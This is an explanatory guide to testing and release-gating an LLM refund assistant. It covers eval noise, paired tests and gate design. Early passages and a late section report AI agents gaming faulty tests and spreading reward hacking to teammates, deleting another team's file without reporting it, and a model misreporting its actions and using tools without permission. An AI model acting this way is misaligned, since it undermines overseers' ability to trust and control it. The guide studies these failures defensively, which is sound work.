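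How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

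Small differences in this ranking may be noise, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters. But the rates were measured in Gray Swan's scenarios, and a refund assistant with different tools and checks could do better or worse.

An agent's surroundings also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheating accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who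 saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents that then saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, still cheated in 59 of 172 cases. The faulty tests made cheating the only way to pass, so these rates probably overstate how often agents would cheat with sound checks. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

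These experiments are relevant to the shop's loop, which also shows the assistant earlier attempts and the verdicts on them. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier work, 72 of 84 agents copied it. Later in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. If a draft fails because it tried to get around a check, the shop should therefore either discard it and generate another without showing the assistant the failed draft, or hand the conversation to staff.

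The assistant also needs a way to report that it can't meet a check. If someone mistypes the refund limit as $10, every correct refund for the kettle will fail, and further retries only reward the assistant for finding a way around the check. The shop can treat the assistant's report as a reason to stop retrying.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The shop could add a final check whose feedback the assistant never sees, such as code that totals all refunds on an order before paying. A draft that fails should go to staff, because retries would gradually reveal what the check tests. Efroni warns that people and language-model judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheats, and instead builds tasks with cheats that software can detect. The refund for the shop's $140 coffee machine can be one such task in its test suite, since code can count how often the assistant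 splits it.

### Delay and cost

Suppose a draft takes four seconds and grading takes three. Every customer then waits at least seven seconds instead of four, and the shop can't display the reply word by word as the assistant writes it. With a limit of three attempts, an easy request takes 1.24 drafts on average, or about 9 seconds, and a hard one takes 2.07, or about 15 seconds. The slowest requests take 21 seconds and may still end with the holding message.

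Best-of-three can run its drafts at the same time, so it takes about seven seconds, but the shop pays for three drafts and three verdicts on every request. For the mix of requests above, the retry loop needs an average of 1.4 drafts and 1.4 verdicts. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer succeeded about as often as using the whole budget and cost 5 to 25% less.

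Staff time is usually the larger expense. If a handover takes six minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $3. Out of 1,000 requests, a second attempt avoids 174 handovers, which saves about $520, but results in 27 more bad replies. The shop therefore saves about $19 per additional bad reply. A third attempt saves only about $11 per additional bad reply. If staff would have answered correctly and a bad reply costs the shop $15 in complaints and lost customers, the second attempt is worth making but the third isn't. A refund paid on someone else's order costs far more, so a draft that fails for that reason should go straight to staff.

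## Telling a real regression from noise

The output gate checks one reply at a time. To decide whether to replace the assistant, the shop uses its test suite, which has grown to 100 cases. The baseline passed 90 of them last week, and a candidate with one edited instruction passes 84 today. The edit may have made the assistant worse, but the score can also drop by six points when nobody has changed anything, so the shop has to measure how much it varies between runs of the same version.

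### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Example in the shop's suite |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The model happens to choose a different first word and ends up refusing the kettle refund |
| Serving | The provider processes the request together with others, which slightly alters the arithmetic |
| A change behind the model's name | The provider updates a safety filter overnight |
| The judge | The judge passes a question on one run and fails the same question on the next |
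| The harness | The order lookup times out |
| The choice of cases | The suite happens to contain many faulty kettles and few late returns |

Every run uses the same cases. The choice of cases matters when the shop uses the score to predict how the assistant will do with new customers, because another 100 equally typical cases would have given a different score.

The harness can affect scores more than teams expect. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The model scored six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, partly because fewer trials crashed, but generous limits also let it try approaches that needed more memory. Anthropic has also seen pass rates change with the time of day but hasn't measured the effect.

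### Why temperature zero doesn't remove it

In practice, a model's replies to the same prompt differ even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. That should make its replies repeatable, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that regression suites and model judges rely on that repeatability.

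Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that always adds in the same order makes the same error every time, so rounding alone wouldn't make replies vary. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the order can depend on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. The batch depends on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause, the reuse of stored calculations for text that the server has already processed. Requests in that study were sent one at a time, so other people's requests couldn't explain the differences.

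A single different token can decide whether a run passes or fails. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

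Temperature zero didn't make the scores in that study any steadier. In one set-up, the standard deviation between runs of Qwen3-32B rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the quantity a team is trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview, another model in the study, solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a simple true/false eval, a question the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. Repeated trials then agree, but results differ more from question to question, so the score depends more on which questions the team chose. The shop should test its assistant at the temperature it uses with customers.

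Some serving software can produce identical replies to identical inputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such mode, but only a team that runs its own model could turn it on. Repeatability can also slow the server. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one request in a batch needed a repeatable reply. Even perfect repeatability wouldn't show whether the edit caused a regression, because the edited instruction changes the model's input and the candidate's replies can change for trivial reasons. One repeatable reply per case also doesn't show how often the assistant succeeds.

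### Changes behind a fixed model name

A provider can change its service without changing the model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has offered `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 and has pointed the name to several successive versions of its model.

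The shop should avoid model names that can switch to a new version, for its assistant as well as its judge. A dated name keeps only part of the system constant, because providers can also change the instructions, safety classifiers and routing around a model. None of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to confirm which version they were serving. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent version changes.

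*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation to the same effect. Anthropic keeps a named model's weights fixed, but its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. Arnob also quotes Anthropic's account of faults in 2025. In the worst hour, the company misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and its own evals missed the degradation that users were reporting.

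The shop should therefore rerun the baseline alongside today's candidate instead of relying on last week's stored score, alternating between the two versions so that any change in the service affects both. If the baseline also passes only 85 cases today, the edited instruction probably isn't the cause. Comparing today's baseline score with last week's also tests whether the provider's service has changed.

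A team that runs an open-weight model should treat new serving software as a new candidate. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the software that ran the model, keeping the model, hardware and temperature of zero fixed. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst scores was about three points, and the largest was 16.6. Some of the differences came from default settings that a team could correct.

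### Isolating the trials

Trials that don't start from a clean copy of the records can affect one another. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to a project's files) left by earlier trials. One success could then help produce the next, so ten passes could not be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The shop's assistant could benefit in the same way. Suppose it adds the note "kettle confirmed faulty, refund due" to the order before issuing the refund. If the harness cancels the refund but leaves the note, the next trial is easier. The harness has to restore the whole order record between trials, along with any saved conversations and cached lookups.

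Trials can also fail together, as they did when the order lookup timed out. The shop should count such errors separately for each version, because they come from one fault in the test setup rather than many failures by the assistant.

### How far apart two scores can be by chance

A score's standard error is roughly how far the score typically falls from the true rate. For a score of 90% on 100 independent cases, the control chart's formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points.

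To compare two independent scores, the shop combines their standard errors as √(3² + 3²), which is 4.2 points. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 times this combined error, or 8.3 points. Two equally good versions, each tested on its own 100 cases, can therefore differ by 8 points by chance, so a fall from 90 to 84 is weak evidence of a regression.

But the shop ran both versions on the same 100 cases, which allows a more sensitive comparison.

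| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline passes** | 82 | 8 |
| **Baseline fails** | 2 | 8 |

The 90 cases where both versions got the same verdict don't help to show which is better. If the edit made no difference, each of the other ten was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 0.11

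This is the p-value of a sign test. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant, so the shop hasn't shown that the candidate is worse, though it may still be. If the candidate had lost 12 cases and gained 2, the p-value would be 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384, or about 0.013, which is good evidence of a regression. Comparing only the totals, 90% and 80%, would give a p-value of about 0.05.

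The sign test can't detect damage to a few cases. If the candidate loses five and gains none, the p-value is 0.06. A staff member should therefore read the traces of the lost cases whatever the p-value. If the assistant quoted the edited instruction before refusing a refund in six of the eight lost cases, that is evidence of a real regression that the count doesn't include.

The shop can also rerun the ten changed cases, perhaps 20 times with each version. It should then judge those cases only on the new trials. It picked them because their verdicts had differed, so the original trials exaggerate the difference.

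### What repeated trials add

Suppose the unchanged assistant always passes 80 of the 100 cases and passes each of the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 90%. About ten verdicts will differ between any two runs, so the shop should expect about ten changed verdicts even from an edit that does nothing.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from differences between cases and a part that comes from differences between trials of the same case:

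variance of the score = (variance between cases + variance within cases / K) / n

Here K is the number of trials per case. In the example, the variance between cases is 0.04 and the average variance within cases is 0.05. The standard error is 3 points with one trial per case and 2.2 points with five. It stays above 2 points however many times the shop repeats the suite, because repeats add no new cases. Treating the 500 trials as independent would give a misleading 1.3 points.

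Repetition helps more when the shop compares versions case by case, since most of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time at the 0.05 level:

detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²(baseline)/K + σ²(candidate)/K) / n)

The σ² terms are the variances within cases, 0.05 for each version here. ω² is the variance of the edit's true effect across cases. If that effect has a standard deviation of ten points, ω² is 0.01, and the results for 100 cases are as follows.

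| Trials per case | Smallest difference the shop can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 points |
| 5 | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 3.4 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points |

Adding new cases helps more than repeating old ones. If the shop ran 500 different cases once each, it could detect a change as small as 4.2 points with the same 500 trials per version. But someone would have to write and check the extra 400 cases, while repeats need only computing time.

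Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar benefit in real results. When Wang compared two typical models by their overall scores on 164 programming problems, with one attempt per problem, the scores had to differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging over repeated attempts reduced the required difference to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

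Wang also points out that the choice of cases doesn't matter if a team cares only about the cases in its suite. If the shop wants to know whether the kettle refund still works, it can run that case repeatedly. But it can tell whether the assistant has become worse for customers in general only if the 100 cases represent them well.

### Related cases and small suites

These calculations assume the cases are independent. Suppose the shop wrote its 100 cases by making five variants of each of 20 real conversations. If the assistant misreads one variant of a message about a faulty kettle, it will probably misread the other four.

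The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises from 3 to 5.2 points. The 100 cases give about as much precision as 33 independent ones. On a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

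Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when mathematics problems are generated from shared templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ in general. Grouping isn't always this important. For a typical coding agent in Qiu's data, a task's software project explained only 3.4% of the variation in results.

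Grouping related cases can also change the result of a sign test. Suppose the shop's 12 lost cases are variants of three conversations, and the 2 gained cases come from two others. Then three conversations got worse and two got better, which is no evidence of a general decline. The shop may still have found a specific fault, because four variants of the kettle case are unlikely to fail together by chance if the baseline passes them reliably.

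The 1.96 and 2.8 in the formulas above come from the normal distribution, which is a good approximation only for large suites. Miller's calculations suggest that new evals should have at least 1,000 questions, but few product teams have that many. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small suites with known true pass rates. At 100 cases, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

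That error is tolerable, but the approximation fails when a version passes every case. If the shop's assistant passes 40 of 40 cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the assistant could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and standard software offers both. For 40 out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%. The sign test doesn't have this problem because it counts the possible splits exactly.

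### Testing identical versions

A team can measure the noise in its own suite by comparing a version with itself (an A/A test). Any difference is noise. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times on 500 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst run of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported gain of two or three points from single runs could easily be noise. With the median spread they observed, a team would need about nine runs of each version to detect a two-point change and 36 to detect a one-point change.

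Arnob's test for the company Verne is much smaller but shows how pairing helps. He ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems, and the scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three points, so a rule that flagged such gaps would have raised ten false alarms. A paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, flagged none. Teams should expect slightly worse results, because a test at the 0.05 level flags about one in 20 pairs of runs from an unchanged model. Setting the temperature to zero did help on these short problems, where only one answer changed across five runs.

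Comparing the averages of three runs per version isn't a reliable way to tell which version is better when the difference is small. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026) gave coding agents one machine-learning task and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. The differences between the pairings were small, and a large difference would take far fewer runs to detect.

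According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the amount of noise depends on the task and the system, so the shop can't use these figures for its own evals. It could run its baseline ten times on the 100 cases. The results would show which cases' scores vary between runs and provide the within-case variance for Miller's formula. If later runs keep scoring higher than earlier ones, something is probably carrying over between trials. To find out how much of the noise comes from the judge, the shop can have the judge grade one stored set of conversations twice.

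### Flaky tests and retries

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Almost every test of a language model is slightly flaky, so requiring every test to pass blocks assistants that work well. Even if each of 100 tests passes 99% of the time, all 100 pass in only 0.99^100, or 37%, of runs.

The common remedy is to retry, but retries also hide real regressions. For each of several rules, the table shows how often 100 healthy tests all pass and how often the rule catches one test whose pass rate has fallen from 99% to 70%.

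| Rule for each test | All 100 healthy tests pass | Catches the test that fell to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 37% | 30% |
| Retry a failure once and accept a pass | 99% | 9% |
| At least 2 of 3 trials pass | 97% | 22% |
| At least 8 of 10 trials pass | 99% | 62% |
| At least 17 of 20 trials pass | 99.6% | 89% |

The two-of-three rule removes nearly all the false alarms, but it is worse than a single trial at catching the damaged test. A test with a 70% pass rate still passes at least two of three trials 78% of the time. Accepting any pass after a retry is worse still. To avoid false alarms and still catch the regression, the shop needs to run more trials and set a minimum for the total number of passes. It could run one trial of each test after every edit, treating failures as a reason to look more closely, and save the 20 trials for versions it might release.

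Retry rules aren't suitable for failures that the shop can't accept even once. An assistant that refunds someone else's order in one of three trials would pass under the two-of-three rule, so any confirmed failure on that criterion should count.

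## Setting the release gate

The shop can now estimate how much its scores vary by chance, but it still has to decide how large a drop in score it will accept in a new version. It should write that limit down before it sees the new version's results. Otherwise someone who wants to release the new version can choose a limit that the results happen to meet.

Most gates combine several kinds of rule, because each kind lets some problems through.

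| Rule | Example | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | At least 85% of cases pass | A drop from 95% to 86% |
| Margin | The candidate is no more than 3 points worse than the baseline | Small losses that add up over several releases |
| Hard limit | No refund on someone else's order in any trial | Any failure that the limit doesn't name |
| Group limit | No large drop on claims over $100 | Small drops, because each group has few cases |

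### Floors

A first release has no baseline, so whether it passes the gate depends mostly on the floor. The shop could base that floor on how often its own staff get refund decisions right.

The floor has to allow for the judge's mistakes. The shop's judge wrongly fails 5% of good conversations, so even a perfect assistant would score about 95%, and a floor of 97% would block nearly every release. A floor also becomes stricter when the team adds harder cases, so an unchanged assistant can miss a floor it cleared a month earlier.

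The strictest floor is 100%. In a lesson on testing the configuration of coding agents, Anthropic describes a gate that blocks a change unless every eval passes, and adds that the threshold may be lower for a suite of 20 to 50 evals. In its example, an engineer at an insurance company shortens the agent's instructions and deletes a line about not logging full responses. The agent then writes a customer's name and phone number into a log. A general privacy check passes because it covers only fields labelled as personal data, but a narrower check fails and blocks the change. Eight of the nine checks passed, so an 85% floor on checks would have allowed the change.

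That strictness is expensive when results vary, because a sound change can easily fail one eval by chance.

### Margins

A margin compares the candidate with the baseline. Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 400 cases, and the candidate fails 20 that the baseline passed and passes 12 that the baseline failed. Only these 32 cases matter, as in the earlier paired comparison.

difference = (12 − 20) / 400 = −2 points

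standard error = √(32 − (12 − 20)² / 400) / 400 = 1.41 points

lower bound = −2 − 1.645 × 1.41 = −4.3 points

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the shop cares about error in only one direction. If the candidate were really 4.3 points worse, a result this good would occur about 5% of the time. The candidate therefore passes a gate with a 5-point margin and fails one with a 3-point margin.

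A gate that blocked only statistically significant regressions would also release this candidate, since the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.22. But such a gate gets more lenient as the suite gets smaller. On 40 cases, a candidate could lose five and gain none, a drop of 12.5 points, without the difference reaching significance. A gate with a margin is harder to pass on a small suite, because it requires evidence that the candidate isn't much worse.

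The table shows how often candidates would pass each margin on 400 cases, if about 8% of verdicts change between versions.

| True change in quality | Passes a 5-point margin | Passes a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 68% |
| 2 points worse | 68% | 17% |
| 3 points worse | 41% | 5% |
| 5 points worse | 5% | Under 1% |

The 3-point margin blocks almost a third of candidates that are just as good as the baseline. The shop would need about 760 cases to pass 90% of them, or about 6,900 with a 1-point margin. Running several trials per case also helps.

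A candidate that misses the margin may still be acceptable. The range here runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.3 points better, which includes values on both sides of the 3-point margin, so it is sensible to hold the candidate and collect more evidence. The shop should decide in advance how much evidence to collect. If it ran the test up to three times and accepted any pass, a candidate that was 3 points worse would have up to a 14% chance of release instead of 5%.

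Margins also allow a slow decline. Five releases that each lose 2 points can all pass a 5-point margin and leave the assistant 10 points worse. The shop can prevent this by setting a minimum score, or by also comparing each candidate with its best past release, rerun on the same day.

### Hard limits and groups of cases

Some failures should block a release however well the system scores overall. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that route support tickets or answer questions from documents. The gate computes a weighted score from measures such as task success, cost and speed, but a policy violation blocks the release whatever the score. Without that rule, under the set of weights that favours speed, a version that broke policy on every ticket, and therefore completed none of them, could still score 61% by being fast, cheap and faithful to its sources.

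A hard limit works only if the tests can trigger the failure. Even 400 trials will usually miss a misdirected refund that happens once in 1,000 conversations. The shop can improve its odds of catching one by adding cases where the mistake is more likely, such as two customers with the same surname and similar orders. The shop still needs the code check that stops such refunds in live use.

Setting a separate limit for each group of cases helps catch faults that affect only some customers. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes separate tests for six kinds of risk, including factual errors, privacy leaks and unfair treatment. Zhou also wants every threshold tied to an action, such as blocking a release or asking for further review. For the shop, the useful groups are faulty items, late returns and claims over $100.

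The shop can't apply the same 3-point margin to each group. With 40 cases in a group, the lower bound would be about 7 points below zero even if both versions had the same score, so almost no candidate could pass. It makes more sense to hold the candidate when a group shows clear evidence of harm, and to have someone read the cases the candidate lost. Checking more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten groups and a 5% chance in each, about 40% of sound candidates will set off at least one.

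### The cost of a wrong decision

The right margin depends on the cost of missing a regression and the cost of blocking a good release. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, a bad reply costs $15, and a false block costs $900 in engineers' time and delay. A 3-point regression adds 30 bad replies, or $450, a day. The control chart described earlier would take five or six days to signal a rise from 5% to 8%, so a missed regression costs about $2,500.

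If 10 of every 100 candidates are 3 points worse than the baseline and the rest are as good as it, the 5-point margin costs the shop about $13,000 per 100 candidates and the 3-point margin about $27,000. The 3-point margin catches more regressions, but its extra false blocks cost more than those catches save. If 40 of every 100 candidates are worse, the 5-point margin costs about $43,000 and the 3-point margin about $22,000. The two margins cost the same when about 22% of candidates are worse.

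Few teams know these numbers precisely, but rough estimates are enough to show which mistake does more harm. Anything that makes a bad release easier to reverse, such as faster detection, is a reason for a looser gate. Frequent false blocks do further harm that is hard to quantify, because a team will start to ignore a gate that stops one sound candidate in three.

### A gate with 38 recorded decisions

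*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports the result of every run of a release gate over four weeks. The gate tested a marketing assistant that combined eight agents, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and hadn't yet launched. Each change merged into the assistant's main code triggered a test run. The 38 runs covered more than 20 internal releases, while the main test suite grew from 59 to 133 cases.

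| Measure | Required for promotion | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% |
| Answers needing evidence that cited some | At least 80% | 50% |

The gate promoted a build that met all five thresholds. It rolled back a build if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, which for evidence coverage meant below 56%. It held any other build for engineers to examine. The gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back 2 and held none. Both rollbacks happened because evidence coverage was 50%.

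Maiorano then ran an ablation, removing parts of the gate and recalculating the 38 decisions. Without the evidence threshold, the gate would have promoted both rejected builds. Removing the safety threshold changed none of the decisions. A gate with only task success and response time would have promoted every build, and so would conventional software tests.

The gate was useful in showing that half of the answers that needed a source lacked one, and by the third run coverage was 100%. But the study is weak evidence that the gate can protect an established product. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, so the gate never caught a later build that was worse than one it had already promoted. The ablation doesn't confirm that the rejected builds were severe failures either, because it defines a severe failure as one that the full gate rolled back, which means the full gate can't miss any.

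The paper also reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs. Stability here is judged by the gate's own five measures, so a fault they can't detect would not have led to a rollback. The assistant also had no outside customers who might have complained about such a fault.

Four of the five thresholds never blocked anything, so the results can't show whether they were set at the right level. Maiorano set the task-success threshold 12 to 15 points below the usual rate to avoid false blocks. The gate had fixed thresholds but no margin, so large drops could pass. Between runs 26 and 27, task success on a suite of 106 cases fell from 97.2% to 91.5%, a difference of six cases, and the gate promoted both runs. The drop may have been noise, but a gate with a margin would have prompted someone to check.

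The safety scores are stranger because, across all 38 runs, they changed only when the size of the suite did. Every run with 59 cases scored 97%, every run with 88 scored 98% and every run with 106 scored 96%. The same few tests may have failed each time, but scores that stayed this constant across so many builds provide no evidence that the gate would detect a drop in safety.

### Comparing the gate with people

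Maiorano also checked the gate's verdicts on individual answers. Two people and a language-model judge graded 60 answers, 40 that the gate had passed and 20 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. The gate's agreement with the two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17 for one and 0.00, no better than chance, for the other.

The published agreement figures are enough to work out how many answers each person accepted.

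| Grader | Accepted, of the 40 the gate passed | Accepted, of the 20 the gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 34 (85%) | 14 (70%) |
| Second person | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
| Judge | 31 (78%) | 13 (65%) |

The second person was just as likely to accept an answer that the gate had failed as one it had passed. This is largely because 16 of the 20 failures were for slow responses, which nobody could see from the text. The other four were for errors such as using the wrong agent. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the graders cover different kinds of failure.

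That conclusion is reasonable for response times, but the comparison hardly tests whether the gate can recognise a bad answer, because none of the 20 failures was for what the answer said. Of the 40 answers that the gate passed, the judge rejected nine for faults such as invented product features, cut-off text and replies in the wrong language. One of the two people rejected six and the other rejected four. If the judge was right, more than a fifth of the answers that the gate passed in this sample were bad.

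The people didn't agree well with each other either, with a kappa of 0.36, which suggests that the grading criteria also needed work.

### Errors in the gate's own code

The paper includes pseudocode for the gate, and it contains a mistake that anyone copying it would inherit. The code compares every measure with its threshold in the same way:

```
for each measure:
    if value < 0.70 × threshold: ROLLBACK
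for each measure:
    if value < threshold: HOLD
otherwise: PROMOTE
```

This works for task success, where higher is better. But the code also counts a response time below the 15-second limit as falling short. It would roll back a build that responded in under 10.5 seconds, hold one that took between 10.5 and 15, and promote only builds that took 15 seconds or more. Applied literally to the 38 published results, the code gives 10 rollbacks, 28 holds and no promotions. The gate actually promoted 36 builds, so the team's software must have handled response time differently.

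The pseudocode for the safety score seems to be reversed as well. It counts an attack as handled safely when the word "blocked" is absent from the record of what the system did. If "blocked" means what it appears to, a system that blocked every attack would score zero. The code also gives a full score for safety, evidence or context when a run has no tests of that kind. A missing measurement should lead to a hold, because otherwise a team could pass the safety threshold by deleting the safety tests.

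The shop can find mistakes like these by testing the gate with invented scores. The gate should pass a fast, accurate version and reject a version that takes 20 seconds or a run with no results for claims over $100.

### Planting regressions

Invented scores test only the decision rule. To test the whole gate, including the cases and graders, a team can damage the system on purpose and see whether the gate blocks it. Maiorano did this with the readiness harness, using GPT-4.1 to sort support tickets into queues. One altered prompt skewed the sorting and another removed important safety instructions. Each prompt ran on about 60 tickets from a customer-support dataset and 60 from an IT dataset.

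| Version | Followed policy, customer support | Followed policy, IT | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.7% | 93.3% | Used as the baseline |
| Skewed sorting | 88.3% | 91.5% | Blocked on both |
| No safety instructions | 0% | 0% | Blocked on both |

The version without the safety instructions shows why the policy limit matters. It sorted 35% of the customer-support tickets correctly, compared with 28% for the original, so a gate that measured only sorting would have ranked it higher.

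Catching a planted fault proves that the gate is connected to the release process and that its graders can detect faults of that kind and size. It doesn't show how often the gate blocks good versions, and this study reports no unchanged or harmless candidate for comparison. The omission matters most for the skewed prompt on IT tickets, where policy compliance fell by less than two points, or one or two tickets. Rerunning the original prompt might have changed as many. If applied literally, the rule that any policy violation blocks a release would also have blocked both baselines, which broke policy on two and four tickets.

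Planted faults also tend to be ones the team already had in mind. The paper's results include a regression that nobody planted. Maiorano revised the prompt to improve it, and the revision made replies faster on both datasets and sorted IT tickets better. But over 600 tickets per dataset, average policy compliance fell from 97.3% to 89.0% for customer support and from 95.7% to 87.5% for IT. That is about as large as the drop the skewed prompt caused on customer-support tickets.

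The shop could plant faults of several sizes. It might delete the one-year rule for faulty items, which should cause many failures, and separately replace 12 of the baseline's 400 results with failures, a 3-point drop. It should also submit the unchanged baseline as a candidate about 20 times. If all 20 pass, the gate might still block up to 14% of equally good versions, but the test would rule out a gate that blocks half of them.

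### When a more capable model fails

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) describes the model as better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

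The shop would have similar worries about an assistant that resolves more claims but sometimes reports refunds it never made. Such an assistant might raise the average score and still deserve rejection. OpenAI's decision worked like a hard limit, because gains in capability didn't make up for losses in honesty and restraint. The decision also depended on a comparison with the previous model.

OpenAI shelved its newest AI model and confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The "bar" could mean a number fixed in advance or a judgment that managers made after seeing the results. The case shows that a large company will give up a planned release because of test results, but it offers little guidance on where to set a threshold.

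Crossing a threshold can also add conditions to a release instead of blocking it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at that level. If the shop let its assistant approve refunds of up to $500, it could use the same kind of rule. The new version might be more useful, but it would have to pass an extra identity check before release.

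### Who may override the gate

The gate will eventually block a version for a bad reason, such as a broken test case, and someone will need the authority to release it anyway. In Anthropic's lesson, the team that owns a change approves it. This is quick and suits small changes that are easy to undo, but the people who built a version usually want to release it. Zhou recommends dividing the work of designing, running and reviewing tests among developers, independent testers and subject experts.

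OpenAI uses a more formal arrangement for its most serious risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisers can't stop a release themselves, so the protection depends on how willing the leaders and the board are to listen to them.

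The shop needs something simpler. The head of customer service, who has to deal with the complaints, could approve an override after recording the reason and a deadline for the fix. For a misdirected refund, the only acceptable reason would be proof that the test case or grader was wrong. The same person should be able to hold back a version that passed, since versions of GPT-4o and Claude Code passed their makers' checks and still served users worse.

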